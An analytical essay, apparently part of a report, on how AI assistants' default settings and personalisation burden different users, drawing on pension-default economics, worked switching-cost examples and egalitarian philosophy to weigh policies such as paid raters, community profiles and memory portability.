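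The field study offers some reassurance, because the differences between groups were small even though the researchers told participants to switch personalisation on in their own accounts. But it compared people by race and gender, using recommendations from a small model, and did not test whether education or fluency affected the accuracy of the answers people received. The harm from a typical memory is probably smaller than the MIT figures suggest, but there is no good estimate for people with little schooling.

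### Who still has work to do?

Inference saves a user time only if

time spent checking + (chance of an error × time to correct it) < time spent teaching

Suppose Elena needs two minutes to find the settings page and write her instruction. If checking the system's memories about her takes a minute and a half, and there is a 50% chance of an error that takes two minutes to fix, inference takes her two and a half minutes on average, longer than writing the instruction. If she has ten preferences to explain, inference could easily save her time.

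Most people probably don't check what the system remembers about them, and many can't because they don't know the memory exists. They spend no time on it, but wrong memories stay and keep affecting the answers they get. Someone who would never have written an instruction may still benefit, because a mostly correct memory could be much better for them than the system's default behavior.

The company's reply is therefore most convincing for people who use a chatbot often, write in a well-supported language, have fairly typical preferences and don't mind what the company stores. It is weaker for people who defy stereotypes, read slowly or have reason to fear disclosure. An immigrant who asks in halting English about her health and her residence permit may save more typing than Elena does, but she also risks more if the software stores what she wrote or misjudges what she can understand. She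 can switch memory off, but then she has to explain her preferences or accept the default.

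## Which default is best when changing it is costly?

People who don't teach an assistant their preferences get its default, so companies have to decide what that default should be. Research on pensions shows that the most popular setting and one near the average can both be poor defaults, because people differ in their switching cost as well as in what they want. The switching cost is what it takes for a user to move from the default to a setting they prefer.

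Many American employers offer a pension plan called a 401(k), in which each employee chooses what share of their pay to save. Employees who never choose get the employer's default, which may be to save nothing. Changing it can take as little as a phone call. Even so, *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) reports that making saving the default can raise participation among new employees by more than 50 percentage points.

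### Requiring people to choose

An employer can also set no default and require everyone to choose. Carroll and colleagues studied a large American financial company that did this until November 1997. New employees had 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join the plan, and about 95% returned it. The company then switched to a telephone system, and anyone who didn't call stayed out of the plan.

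Three months after starting work, employees who had to choose were 28 percentage points more likely to have joined the savings plan than those hired later. The later group took up to 30 months to reach similar savings rates. The company also made the plan more attractive when it introduced the telephone system, so the effect of requiring a choice may be larger than 28 points. Requiring a choice mattered most to people who would otherwise have saved little. Among the top quarter of savers, balances relative to pay were nearly the same under both systems.

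Reminding people seems to do much less. At another company, researchers mailed a survey about saving to 1,503 employees who hadn't joined the plan. Of the 123 who answered, 3.3% joined within four months, compared with 3.7% of those who didn't answer.

To work out when requiring a choice is best, Carroll and colleagues built a model of an employee whose ideal savings rate is s and whose employer sets a default of d. For every period she stays at the default, she loses

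L = κ(s − d)²

where κ sets how much a given gap matters. Leaving the default takes time, and some weeks are busier than others, so it can be sensible to wait for a quiet one. But she may also procrastinate. The model represents this with a number, β, which is 1 for someone who weighs today's effort fairly against later benefits and 0.5 for someone who counts all later benefits at half their value.

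The best policy depends on how much people procrastinate and how widely their ideal rates vary:

- If people procrastinate little and want similar rates, the best default is in the middle, where nobody loses much.
- If they procrastinate little but want very different rates, the best default is towards one end. People who want something close to it can wait for a convenient moment, while those who want something very different have a strong reason to leave immediately.
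- If they procrastinate more, requiring a choice is best when their ideal rates differ widely. With severe procrastination, it is best even when the differences are small.

The model assumes that employees know what is best for them. Carroll and colleagues think this is roughly true of how much to save, but not of which funds to invest in, because people often know little about funds and treat the default as advice. They therefore recommend a default for investments, even if the employer requires employees to choose a savings rate.

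The same distinction applies to AI. Elena can easily say whether she wants short or long answers. But if an assistant asks her which of five models should handle her request, she is like an employee choosing funds, and the company probably knows better than she does which one to use.

### When a worse default helps

A default further from what someone wants can leave them better off. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2003), in *Passive Decisions and Potent Defaults*, show this with a simpler version of the model. In nine pay periods out of ten, changing the savings rate takes effort worth about a day's pay, and in the tenth it takes none. The employee has a β of two-thirds and wrongly believes she won't procrastinate next time.

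| Loss per pay period at the default | What she does | Expected total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 days' pay | Waits until changing is free | 0.45 days' pay |
| 0.5 days' pay | Waits until changing is free | 4.5 days' pay |
| 0.6 days' pay | Changes immediately | 0.9 days' pay |

If she waits, her expected loss is nine times the loss per period. Someone who didn't procrastinate would act once the loss reached 0.1, but she doesn't act until it reaches 0.6. Between those two points, she puts off a change that would benefit her. Similarly, Elena might put up with slightly long answers for years, but she would go to the settings page on the first day if she couldn't read the answers at all.

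A company can't rely on this to choose its default. When Choi and colleagues applied the model to four real employers, the best default ranged from 0% to 15% of pay. At one employer, assuming a moderate loss from saving at the wrong rate, they got a best default of 2% when they estimated preferences from employees with three to five years' service and 14% when they used those with five to seven years. These two groups saved an average of 7.5% and 8.0%. A company that based its default on such a small difference could easily end up at the wrong extreme.

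A deliberately poor default also harms anyone who keeps it. In the model, everybody knows they can change the default, knows what they want instead and eventually gets a free moment to act. But many ChatGPT users didn't know its memory bank existed. A default bad enough to make Elena act could leave Tunde with worse answers indefinitely, because he may not find the settings or be able to describe what he wants in English.

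### Who stays with a poor default

A British company came close to testing this when it automatically enrolled new employees at a savings rate of 12%. It did not match the first 12% of pay that an employee saved, but it fully matched the next 6%. So 12% was probably a bad rate to stay at, since employees gave up a lot of take-home pay without getting any match.

*Automatic Enrollment with a 12% Default Contribution Rate* (Beshears, Guo and colleagues, 2023) found that 25% of employees were still at the default after a year, compared with about half in plans with lower defaults. Most people did leave, as the theory predicts. But those who stayed earned about a third less than expected for people saving 12%, based on the pay of employees at other rates. A preference for 12% among low-paid employees doesn't seem to explain this, because those who left moved further from 12% than better-paid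 employees did, and so had more reason to leave. The study covers only one company and has no comparison group with a different default.

In *Who Is Easier to Nudge?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2016) found similar results in data from ten large companies. They estimated the share of employees who were still at a default they didn't want after two years. It was 10.2 percentage points higher among those with below-median incomes. About a third of this gap arose because the two income groups wanted different rates. The remaining 7.1 points came from lower-paid employees being slower to leave the default, even when they wanted the same rate as higher-paid employees.

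The data don't show why they were slower. They may have had less time or financial knowledge, or procrastinated more. They may also have lost less from a wrong savings rate, in which case staying with the default did them less harm than it seems.

Experiments can separate the effect of a default from what people wanted beforehand. In *Do Nudges Reduce Disparities?*, Mrkva, Posner and colleagues (2021) gave 825 people five financial decisions, such as which credit card debt to repay first. For each decision, the researchers randomly preselected the answer that would save the most money, a worse answer or no answer. People chose the best answer 78% of the time when it was preselected, 71% when nothing was preselected and 62% when a worse answer was preselected.

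Preselecting an option had more than twice as large an effect on people in the lower half of socioeconomic status, a measure combining education, occupation and income. Good defaults narrowed the gap between higher- and lower-status participants, and bad ones widened it. Lower-status participants also kept the preselected option more often when there was no correct answer, as in a choice between painkillers. Choosing how an assistant should write is closer to this kind of choice.

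Knowledge seems to explain most of the difference. Once the researchers accounted for financial literacy and skill with numbers, socioeconomic status made almost no difference to the effect of defaults. In a later experiment that included business students, status made no difference, but people with below-average financial literacy were still much more susceptible. Few participants anticipated this influence, and in the first experiment they predicted that they would do about equally well with a good default and a bad one.

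If the effect that Mrkva and colleagues found carries over to AI systems, which they didn't test, the choice of default matters most to the users least likely to change it. It might not carry over, because someone who knows little about pensions may know exactly how long an answer should be. But a user who doesn't know what custom instructions are is at a similar disadvantage on a settings page.

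### When some people can switch more easily

Carroll and colleagues assume that everybody faces the same range of switching costs. If the range differs from person to person, the best default depends partly on what the people with high costs want.

Suppose 100 users differ in how plainly they want an assistant to write, on a scale from 0 (very technical) to 10 (very plain). Sixty want 2 and can switch at a cost of 1. The other forty, including Tunde, want 8, but switching costs them 5 because the settings page is hard for them to find or read. Each user either puts up with the default or switches, whichever is cheaper:

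loss = the smaller of (distance from the default) and (switching cost)

| Default | Loss for each of the sixty | Loss for each of the forty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, what the majority wants | 0 | 5 | 200 |
| 4.4, the average | 1 | 3.6 | 204 |
| 8, what the minority wants | 1 | 0 | 60 |

The majority's preference is a much worse default than the minority's. With the default at 2, the forty are six points away from what they want, so they switch and lose 5 each by doing so. With the default at 8, the sixty switch and lose only 1 each. The average is slightly worse than the majority's preference, because the sixty switch and the forty keep a default they don't want.

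This result depends on how easily the sixty can switch. If each of them loses more than 3.33 by switching, their total loss with the default at 8 exceeds 200, and a default of 2 becomes better. If each loses 4, for example, the total loss with a default of 8 is 240.

The advantage of setting the default at 8 also depends on people switching when it is worth their while, which the pension research gives good reason to doubt. If half of each group never gets round to switching, the total loss is 210 with the default at 8 and 220 with the default at 2, so the advantage almost disappears. If more than about 54% of each group fail to switch, 2 is the better default. About three-quarters of weekly chatbot users in the UK said they didn't typically change their chatbot's tone. Some of them were presumably happy with it, but a company shouldn't assume the rest would change a default that didn't suit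 them.

Finally, the forty have to want roughly the same thing. If half want 7 and half want 9, a default of 8 produces a total loss of 100, still half the loss from a default of 2. But suppose twenty want 8 and the other twenty, perhaps specialists who write in Yoruba, want 0. A default of 8 then produces a loss of 160, since the sixty lose 1 each and the twenty specialists lose 5 each. A default of 2 produces a loss of 140. When people who find switching hard disagree this much, no single default can suit them all, and the majority's preference may be the best compromise.

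### A general rule

A common rule of thumb, from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, is to choose the default that the fewest people leave. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell (2020), in *Optimal Default Options*, show that when switching costs are small, the best default is approximately the one that keeps the most people, with each person counted according to a weight:

weight = η × (1 − 1/(3β))

Here η is the person's switching cost divided by the average, and β measures procrastination as before. Someone with five times the switching cost counts five times as much. Procrastinators count for less because they tend to stay even with defaults that suit them badly, so their staying is weaker evidence that a default is good for them. If β is below one-third, the weight is negative and the best default is one that people leave, as in Choi and colleagues' model.

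When everybody wants one of a few distinct settings, as in the example, each person's weight is their switching cost, η. A default of 8 is better because it spares forty people a switching cost of 5 each, for a total of 200, while a default of 2 spares sixty people a switching cost of 1 each, for a total of 60.

Without the weights, the rule can fail if people who find it hard to switch want something different from everyone else. In one simulation, Bernheim and Mueller Gastell assigned the highest switching costs to the people who wanted the highest savings rates. The unweighted rule never reached 95% of the possible benefit, while the weighted rule reached more than 99% as long as a little over half of people left the default. When preferences and switching costs were only weakly related, ignoring the weights did little harm.

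A company therefore needs to know whether users who find the default hard to change want different answers from everyone else. The evidence on demographic groups is too limited to settle this. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell suggest requiring a trial group to choose, which would show what people want, and asking people what they would pay to avoid a similar task. An AI company would do better to measure how long the task takes, because poorer users will offer less money to avoid the same effort.

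The weighted rule still has two weaknesses. It assumes that users already know what they want, but Elena may need to see several answers before she can describe her preference. It can also fail when switching costs are large. At a default of 3, nobody in the example gains anything by switching. The sixty are one point away and have a switching cost of 1, and the forty are five points away and have a switching cost of 5. If they all stay, the company sees no complaints and no changed settings, but the total loss is 260, higher than at any other default between 2 and 8.

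### Comparing the rules

The table compares the candidate rules in the original example and in the version where the forty disagree. The largest individual loss is in brackets.

| Rule | Default when all forty want 8 | Total loss (largest) | Default when twenty want 8 and twenty want 0 | Total loss (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority preference | 2 | 200 (5) | 2 | 140 (5) |
| Average preference | 4.4 | 204 (3.6) | 2.8 | 204 (5) |
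| Fewest people switch | 3 | 260 (5) | 3 | 220 (5) |
| Least total loss after switching | 8 | 60 (1) | 2 | 140 (5) |
| Best for the worst-off | 8 | 60 (1) | 4 | 220 (4) |
| Separate default for each group | 2 or 8 | 0 (0) | 0, 2 or 8 | 0 (0) |
| Ask first, at full switching cost | None | 260 (5) | None | 260 (5) |

Defaulting to the majority's preference requires the least information, and pooled training already tends towards it when raters choose consistently. It works well if most people want the same thing or if everybody can switch equally easily. Defaulting to the average preference is harder to defend for settings like this one, because it can produce a style that nobody asked for.

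Minimising the total loss and protecting the worst-off lead to the same default in the original example, but not when the forty disagree. Moving the default from 2 to 4 then reduces the largest loss from 5 to 4. Only the twenty users who want 8 benefit, by one point each. Each of the sixty loses one more point and each specialist loses two more, so the total loss rises by 80. Whether the change is justified depends on how much priority the worst-off deserve.

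Separate defaults avoid the conflict if the company can tell who wants what. Suppose it guesses each user's group and is wrong 10% of the time. Six of the sixty then lose 1 each and four of the forty lose 5 each, for a total of 26. Guessing is better than giving everyone 8 as long as the error rate is below about 23%. But the calculation leaves out the disclosure and stereotyping that guessing can involve. The benefit may also be small where a pooled default is already good, since PRISM-X found only a small further gain from training on each person's own ratings.

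A company can avoid some of these risks by basing the default on the task instead of the person. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router, software that chooses between a quick model and a slower reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, the choice depends on the type of conversation, its complexity and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". Users previously had to pick a reasoning model themselves, and few did. Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) took this as evidence that many people weren't getting the most out of AI.

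Willison (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the share of users who used reasoning models each day rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. The launch also brought a new model and much publicity, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the router. The figures also don't show that people got better answers. But the change is large, and it fits Carroll and colleagues' argument for using a default where the company has better information than the user.

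Asking first has the opposite strength: it uses what only the user knows. It is a poor choice if answering is as hard as finding and changing the setting, since everyone then bears the full switching cost. But answering an on-screen question, written in the user's own language with two sample answers, could take much less effort. At a cost of 0.5 per user, the total is 50, which is lower than the total for even the best single default in the original example.

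Carroll and colleagues describe Quick Enrollment, which made it easier to join a pension plan. Employees who hadn't joined received a postcard with a savings rate and an investment already filled in, and only had to sign and return it. The postcard and an online version raised participation by 10 to 25 percentage points. An assistant could similarly offer a few ready-made styles, as long as they include what people who find it hard to switch want.

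If the company preselects one of the answers, the question becomes a default again, though perhaps a weak one. *How to choose a default* (Beshears, Mason and Benartzi, 2022) studied about 12,000 employees who visited a website to choose a savings rate. Some saw an empty box and others saw 7% or 10% filled in. In the model that best fits this and two similar experiments, a prefilled number affects only people who would otherwise have chosen a rate within 1.5 percentage points of it. For example, someone who wanted 6% has about a one in three chance of moving towards a prefilled 7%. These employees had already come to the page to make a choice, so the result is weak evidence about people who never open the settings.

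### How assistants differ from pensions

Employees joining a pension plan make one or two decisions, while an assistant has settings for length, tone, layout, memory and much else. If new users had to choose all of them, setup would take a long time and would be hardest on people who read slowly. People who change one setting don't necessarily check the others. At the British company with the 12% default, 66% of employees kept the default investment for their first year, and Beshears and colleagues found that 73% of them had changed their savings rate. An AI company could ask about the one or two settings on which users differ most and choose sensible defaults for the rest.

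An assistant can also wait to ask about a preference until the user has seen an example. A new employee has to choose a savings rate before seeing how the plan works, but an assistant can give Elena a bulleted answer and then ask whether she would prefer prose. With the bullets in front of her, she can answer in seconds. If the assistant asks after every reply, though, the interruptions could burden her more than the bullets do.

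Elena can also correct a single answer by typing "shorter", whereas a saver can't easily correct a single month's pension contribution. This makes a poor default less harmful on any given day, but may also make the default last longer, because a small, repeated annoyance is the kind of loss that people in Choi and colleagues' model keep putting up with. A very poor default might not send users to the settings page either, because they can stop using the assistant instead. A first-time user may conclude that AI isn't useful to them, and the company will never learn what they wanted.

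The largest difference between defaults for saving and defaults for an assistant's memory is how they affect other people. How much someone saves mostly affects their own household, but an assistant's memory can store details about a friend's illness or a child's problems at school. Even if most users want memory on, the people they write about may have good reason to want it off.

Bernheim and Mueller Gastell extend their analysis to choices that affect others. Suppose people's preferred settings follow a bell curve and each step up the scale benefits third parties by the same amount. If people don't procrastinate too badly, the best default is between the 50th and 84th percentiles of what users want for themselves, and it moves closer to the 84th as the benefit to others grows. On a privacy scale, this default would be more protective than the typical user would choose, but users could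 still change it.

Some protections should apply whatever the user's settings. For example, an assistant should refuse to help a user track a former partner's movements. Making this protection easy to turn off would be a disadvantage, because the person who most wants to turn it off is the one it is meant to stop.

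## Who should bear the cost, and how could it be shifted?

Getting a suitable assistant costs some users more than others, but that alone isn't unfair. Oliver, another invented user, likes long, leisurely answers and has to ask for them because his assistant's default is brief. Amina, also invented, lives in Kano, in northern Nigeria, and reads only Hausa. If the assistant writes bad Hausa, she can't fix that with an instruction. Philosophers disagree about when other people should help with costs like these, which bears on what companies and governments should pay for.

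### Should people pay for their own tastes?

In *What Is Equality?*, Dworkin (1981) imagines a wealthy father writing his will. One of his children is blind and another is a playboy with expensive tastes. If the father wants all his children to be equally satisfied with their lives, both have a claim to extra money. Dworkin thinks this is the wrong aim, and that people should instead have equal resources and pay for their tastes out of their own share.

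Clayton (2000), in *The Resources of Liberal Equality*, explains Dworkin's test, under which shares are equal if nobody would rather have someone else's bundle of resources. Oliver and his neighbour have the same assistant and settings page, so Oliver has no less than his neighbour even though he likes the default less. He can therefore reasonably take two minutes to write an instruction. If the company spent more on him, other users would have to cover it through their fees. John Rawls also held people responsible for their tastes, and objected to treating them as "passive carriers of desires".

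For disabilities, Dworkin would instead compensate people by the amount of insurance they would have bought, on average, if everyone had had equal money and faced the same risk. The idea extends fairly naturally to Amina. Suppose one person in 20 grows up with a language that assistants handle badly, and loses 40 hours a year as a result. If nobody knew who it would be, full cover would take about two hours a year from each person, and many would probably buy it. The same reasoning limits compensation, because a language with a few hundred speakers might cost so much per person to support that few people would insure for it.

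In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, Cohen (1989) argues against Dworkin that compensation should depend on whether people are responsible for a disadvantage, regardless of whether it comes from their tastes or their resources. He describes Paul, who loves photography but can't afford it, and Fred, who loves fishing, which is cheap. Paul can't help disliking fishing, so Cohen would subsidise his photography but give nothing to Louis, a character of Dworkin's who has trained himself to need old claret and plovers' eggs.

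Cohen would ask whether a person could have avoided the disadvantage and, if not, whether they could overcome it now. The table applies these questions to three users.

| User | Could have avoided the cost? | Could overcome it now? | What Cohen's view implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who trained himself to want answers in verse | Yes | Doesn't matter | No claim on others |
| Oliver, if he has always liked long answers | No | Yes, with an instruction | Help with the effort, such as an easier setting |
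| Amina | No | Only by learning English | Better Hausa, if this costs less than teaching her English |

If it took Amina 500 hours to learn to read English well, and improving the assistant's Hausa cost a few dollars per speaker, it would clearly be better to improve the assistant. *Language and luck* argues that nobody deserves to do worse because of their language group. As remedies, it considers giving everyone a shared language or giving speakers of every language similar advantages. For AI, these would mean teaching everyone English or making assistants work well in many more languages.

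According to Clayton, one of Dworkin's two replies to Cohen is that nobody fully chooses their tastes. Louis chose to cultivate his, but only because of some deeper conviction that he didn't choose. If people are responsible only for what they choose, Cohen would have to compensate everybody, including Louis.

The other reply is that people can't sensibly call a taste bad luck if they are glad to have it. Clayton gives the example of Michael, who used to love football and now loves cricket, which costs more. He is less satisfied overall but thinks his life is better, so it would be strange for him to ask for compensation. Oliver would probably feel the same about his love of long answers. Dworkin makes an exception for tastes that people wish they didn't have. For example, a man might be unable to bear tap water but see no good reason to dislike it.

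Amina may be proud of her language, but this doesn't count against her. She can't read English, and she can want to be able to without wanting to give up Hausa. A bilingual user who prefers Hausa on principle is a harder case. Cohen would say she is unlucky that her preference is costly, even if she is glad to have it. Dworkin treats other people's preferences as part of the background against which we judge what is fair, so for him she can't complain just because few others share hers.

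The same dispute arises over every uncommon preference, because the default suits the majority partly because there are more of them. Cohen's argument seems stronger for language than for style. There is little Hausa online partly because many of its speakers are poor, not just because of what people like to read and write.

A company often can't tell a taste from a need. Elena chooses short answers because she likes them, while someone recovering from a brain injury may choose the same setting because they can't follow long ones. Finding out who deserves help would require intrusive questions. Cohen jokes about this problem by imagining a "Ministry of Equality" official who asks people whether they are unusually happy. When a setting is cheap to provide, it is better to make it easy for everyone, including Oliver.

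### Equal settings, unequal results

In a 1979 lecture, the economist Amartya Sen argued that egalitarians should try to make people's "basic capabilities" equal, as Robeyns recounts in *On G. A. Cohen's "On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice"*. These are the things a person is actually able to do. Equal resources can leave people with very unequal capabilities, since someone who can't walk needs more money than others to get around.

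Everyone with a free ChatGPT account gets the same 1,500 characters for custom instructions, but Amina can do less with them than Oliver can. On Sen's view, a company should check whether she can understand an answer about a medicine, not just whether she has the same settings as everyone else. Oliver has a much weaker claim, because he can use a short answer even if he doesn't enjoy it.

This is also a reason not to rely on satisfaction ratings. Cohen argues that Tiny Tim, who is disabled but cheerful, still has a claim to a wheelchair. Amina might similarly give a thumbs-up to poor Hausa if she has never seen an assistant write it well.

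Under Rawls's difference principle, social and economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged members of society. He meant this for a society's main institutions, so a company can't simply apply it to a product's settings. He also judged who is worst off by things like income and opportunities, not by how well one product suits them. A wealthy lawyer who wants every answer in verse is therefore still among the best-off. Someone following Rawls would start with poor people whom the default serves badly.

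### Should those who value personalisation pay for it?

The best argument for charging users for personalisation is that it costs money to provide and people value it very differently. In PRISM-X, participants bid only about $0.10 a week more for the personalised model than for the pooled one. If everyone paid for personalisation through higher fees, many people would be paying for something they barely wanted. Charging only the users who choose it gives them what they like and leaves nobody else worse off.

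The following table gives invented values for three policies, after subtracting any fee.

| Policy | Value to a paying user | Value to a non-paying user |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 5 | 5 |
| Paid personalisation | 8 | 5 |
| Paid personalisation, with part of the fee spent on a better default | 7 | 6 |

Only the first policy treats both users equally, but it leaves one of them worse off than paid personalisation would, and it helps nobody. This is the levelling-down objection to equality. A Rawlsian can avoid it by choosing the third policy, which is best for the person who has least.

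Another response is to object only to some inequalities. Hausman (2014) reports that the philosopher Larry Temkin considers inequality bad only if it is undeserved. By that standard, a gap between Oliver and an equally well-off neighbour who can't be bothered to write an instruction may be acceptable, but the gap between Oliver and Amina is bad. Taking away Oliver's long answers would still not help Amina use the system in Hausa.

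The objection is weaker when users compete. If two people apply for the same job and only one can afford an assistant that writes in a convincing personal style, the other's chances fall. The non-paying user's value in the second row might then be 4 instead of 5, and limiting paid personalisation would help someone. Kirk and colleagues add that if private companies provide personalised models, their customers set the priorities and gain most from improvements. Charging can therefore affect non-paying users later, even if it leaves them no worse off at first.

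Charging also works badly for people who are short of both money and time. A student with little money can spend time teaching an assistant, and a busy lawyer can pay for a better service. Someone with two low-paid jobs may not be able to do either.

### When one person's teaching helps others

Teaching an AI system can help other users as well as the person doing the teaching. Suppose Amina spends three minutes correcting an answer in Hausa, and the company uses her correction in training. If this saves each of 10,000 later users one second, it saves them almost three hours in total. Amina gets hardly any of that benefit, so she has little reason to make the correction. Economists call something like this a public good, and people tend to supply too little of it unless somebody pays them.

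With personalisation, users do some of the judging that AI companies have usually paid crowdworkers to do. Kirk and colleagues compare this unpaid work to writing product reviews and editing Wikipedia.

*Linguistic Justice* (Van Parijs, 2002) describes a similar problem with languages. When only one of two groups learns the other's language, both can then talk to each other, but that group has done all the learning. Van Parijs considers this unjust unless the groups share the cost. His *Tackling the Anglophones' free ride* proposes that each group should pay in proportion to its benefit.

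One rule would split the cost of correcting an assistant in proportion to who benefits. Suppose Hausa speakers do $100,000 worth of this work, and as a result the company gains $300,000 and the speakers save time worth $200,000. The company gets 60% of the benefit, so under this rule it should pay the speakers $60,000. But the speakers would still bear the other $40,000, however poor they are. If they are entitled to a usable assistant as a matter of justice, they shouldn't have to pay for it in proportion to how much they need it.

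Users have a case for payment only when their teaching helps others. If a user tells the system not to use lists and that preference stays in her own settings, the company owes her nothing for it. The first few people with an unusual taste may have the strongest claim to payment, since their choices can teach the system the most.

A company that pays for each rating also gives people a reason to click quickly without reading. It could instead pay by the hour and check the ratings for consistency, or give contributors free months of a subscription. Free months would cost the company less but would be worth little to Amina while the assistant still writes poor Hausa.

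### Paying raters and funding language data

Paying under-represented people to rate responses mainly helps users who never teach the system their preferences, because it can improve the default responses. It can also be cheap, since 200 raters working three hours each would cost $9,330 at the $15.55 an hour that Peng and colleagues paid people to judge phone screens. If the better default saved more than 18,000 people two minutes each, it would save more time than the 600 hours the raters spent.

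The new raters would need varied responses to choose from. Age and nationality are poor predictors of how someone wants an answer written, so a company might do better to recruit people who read slowly, use a screen reader or have given up on AI, because they are more likely to know what is wrong with the default.

Wang and colleagues suggest going further by making default content less Western, so that majority groups share the discomfort of an imperfect fit. This makes sense where the majority can switch easily and the minority can't, as in the earlier example about switching. If the new default suited the minority no better, the change would only leave the majority worse off.

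For Amina, language data matters more than anything she could do herself. She can tell an assistant to use respectful forms of address, but she can't use a settings page to teach it to write natural Hausa. Paid writers and speakers could supply text, recordings and comparisons of answers. *Four Conceptions of Linguistic Disadvantage* (Shorten, 2016) distinguishes between correcting a linguistic inequality and compensating for it. A cheaper subscription would compensate Hausa speakers, while better data would correct the inequality and also help people who use the assistant for free.

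A company may hesitate to pay for data that its competitors could use too. This is an argument for public funding, with the data open to everyone, but taxpayers would then be subsidising some very rich companies. As a compromise, companies that train on the data could contribute according to how much they use it, which is close to Van Parijs's rule.

### Starting profiles written by communities

A group of people with similar needs could write a starting profile for an assistant, which others could select and change. An association of Hausa teachers might specify natural phrasing, forms of address and local examples. A charity for people with aphasia, which makes it hard to use or understand language, might ask for short sentences and one idea at a time.

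If a profile takes ten hours to write and 5,000 people use it, the work comes to about seven seconds per user. If each user instead spent two minutes writing their own instruction, the total would be 167 hours. A shared profile also helps people who can recognise a good answer but can't describe one. Kirk and colleagues mention the related ideas of grouping like-minded users and letting users define a set of guiding principles for the model.

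The main danger is that a few people speak for everyone. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that people within the same country disagree widely about which answers they prefer, so a single "Nigerian" profile would probably suit many Nigerians badly. Profiles based on identity can also lead to the stereotyped answers that many participants in Wang and colleagues' study feared. A profile based on a need, such as plain language or compatibility with a screen reader, makes fewer assumptions about the person. Users should be able to read and edit their profile or choose a different one, and the software shouldn't assign one based on their name or location.

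Kirk and colleagues warn that asking minority communities to adapt the system can reinforce the inequality that the adaptation is meant to reduce. The Hausa teachers would have to write the profile, test it and revise it whenever the company released a new model, while most English speakers would get a good default without any work. Paying the teachers would deal with part of this problem, but they would also need some control over how the company used their work, and the right to refuse without leaving Hausa speakers with a worse service.

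Some communities may prefer to build their own assistants. Wang and colleagues point to early examples, including Jacaranda Health's open model in five African languages. This gives the builders more control but more work, since they have to maintain a whole system instead of a page of instructions.

### Asking one question when it matters

A well-timed question, like the one after Elena's bulleted answer, helps people who know what they want but not where to find the setting. Asking everyone saves time overall if

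share of users who would change the setting × time each of them saves > time needed to answer

Suppose it takes each user five seconds to answer a question about whether they want shorter answers. If 30% do and each of them saves five minutes over a year, the average saving is 90 seconds per user, so the question is well worth asking. If only 1% do, the average saving is three seconds, and the question wastes time overall. A company that asked only when a question saved time overall would therefore never ask about many uncommon preferences.

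The rule gives a different result for a rare but serious need. If 1% of users rely on a screen reader and the right layout saves each of them an hour a year, the average saving across all users is 36 seconds a year. The company could also ask only when there is some sign of a problem, such as a user requesting the same change twice. Kirk and colleagues mention a similar method from machine learning, called uncertainty sampling, which collects answers on the cases where the software's predictions are least certain.

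A question in English doesn't help Amina, and a written question may not help someone who reads with difficulty. The assistant would have to ask them in their own language or aloud, and show or play an example of each option.

### Publishing results for people who haven't taught the system

A company could test its assistant on new accounts with no memory or custom instructions and publish the results by user group. People from each group would do the same tasks and judge the answers, and the company would report how often they got something usable and how long it took. This would make it harder for the company to overlook users whom the default serves badly, though it wouldn't directly save anyone time.

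Suppose the default works 80% of the time for nine in ten users and 50% of the time for the rest. The average is 77%. The company could raise it to 77.9% by gaining either one point for the majority or nine for the minority. The average makes these look equally good, and the first is probably easier. Reporting results separately for each group would show which one the company had chosen.

The company should publish each group's result as well as the gap between them, because it could close the gap by making the default worse for the majority. It shouldn't guess ordinary users' race or education to produce these figures. Paid volunteers can knowingly provide this information, although the results for small groups will be uncertain. Wang and colleagues also want companies to tell researchers and regulators more about memory and personalisation, because most users can't monitor these systems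 themselves.

### Moving memories between assistants

Memory import mainly helps people who have already taught one assistant. Gaertner (2026) points out in *A Durable Synthesis of You* that the log in Google's demonstration of its import tool came from remarks made over months of chats. Someone who has never used an assistant has no log to import. Amina may have one, but moving it won't improve the new assistant's Hausa.

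People who have put the most into teaching an AI system, such as someone with atypical speech who has recorded their voice for it, could gain the most from being able to take their data to another company. But current import tools are mostly for text. According to *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026), Google and Meta accept chat files from other services.

Users often can't easily choose which parts of their data to move, so a record of an illness may be transferred along with a preference for short answers. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, has built a free tool called Selective Memory that searches an exported file for signs of sensitive topics, such as health or money, and lets the user remove conversations or blank out details. It runs on the user's own device, so the file doesn't have to go to another company. But users have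 to install the programming language Python and review conversations one at a time, which makes the tool impractical for many of the people this report is most concerned with.

An exported history can also be dangerous. Tech and Social Cohesion gives the example of someone in a conflict zone who has to show their phone at a checkpoint. A tool designed elsewhere could miss that religion, ethnicity or attendance at a protest may be sensitive there.

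Portability could do more for users who haven't taught an assistant their preferences if companies agreed on a format for preferences as well as memories. The Hausa teachers could then write one profile for every assistant, and a new user could start with it without any history to import. Easier switching might also push companies to improve their defaults, but they might compete for people who arrive with long profiles, since those people use AI the most.

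### Limits at several levels

Shifting the cost of teaching also raises the question of who may decide how an assistant behaves. Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of control:

- **Tier one** contains restrictions that nobody further down can remove, such as those on terrorist content and threats of violence. They depend on national or international law, and the company that provides the model has to apply them.
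- **Tier two** contains restrictions and requirements that the model's provider, or a company building a product with it, chooses to add. A business might require its own house style, for example.
- **Tier three** contains the user's own preferences, within the limits set above.

Oliver could therefore have a rude or sarcastic assistant if the provider allowed it, but he couldn't have one that helped him build a bomb.

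Kirk and colleagues designed the tiers to limit harm, but the second tier could also save users work. Suppose a clinic in Kano builds an assistant for 20,000 patients. It can make short answers in plain Hausa the default, and each patient can still ask for something different. The clinic pays for the setup once, and patients who want that style don't have to change any settings.

The proposal does not require anyone to provide a usable default. Its first tier contains only prohibitions, and the requirements in its second tier are optional. A government that wanted to guarantee one would have to add a duty to provide it, perhaps starting with public services, where people may have no alternative to the assistant.

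The tiers also give the most power to the companies at the top, because a restriction on a widely used model affects every product built with it. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't settled which rules belong at which level, and that people who run open models themselves may be able to avoid the limits. The first tier is also tied to national law, so in a country that bans information about homosexuality, a restriction that nobody can remove could stop a gay user from getting the advice he needs, however much effort he put into asking.
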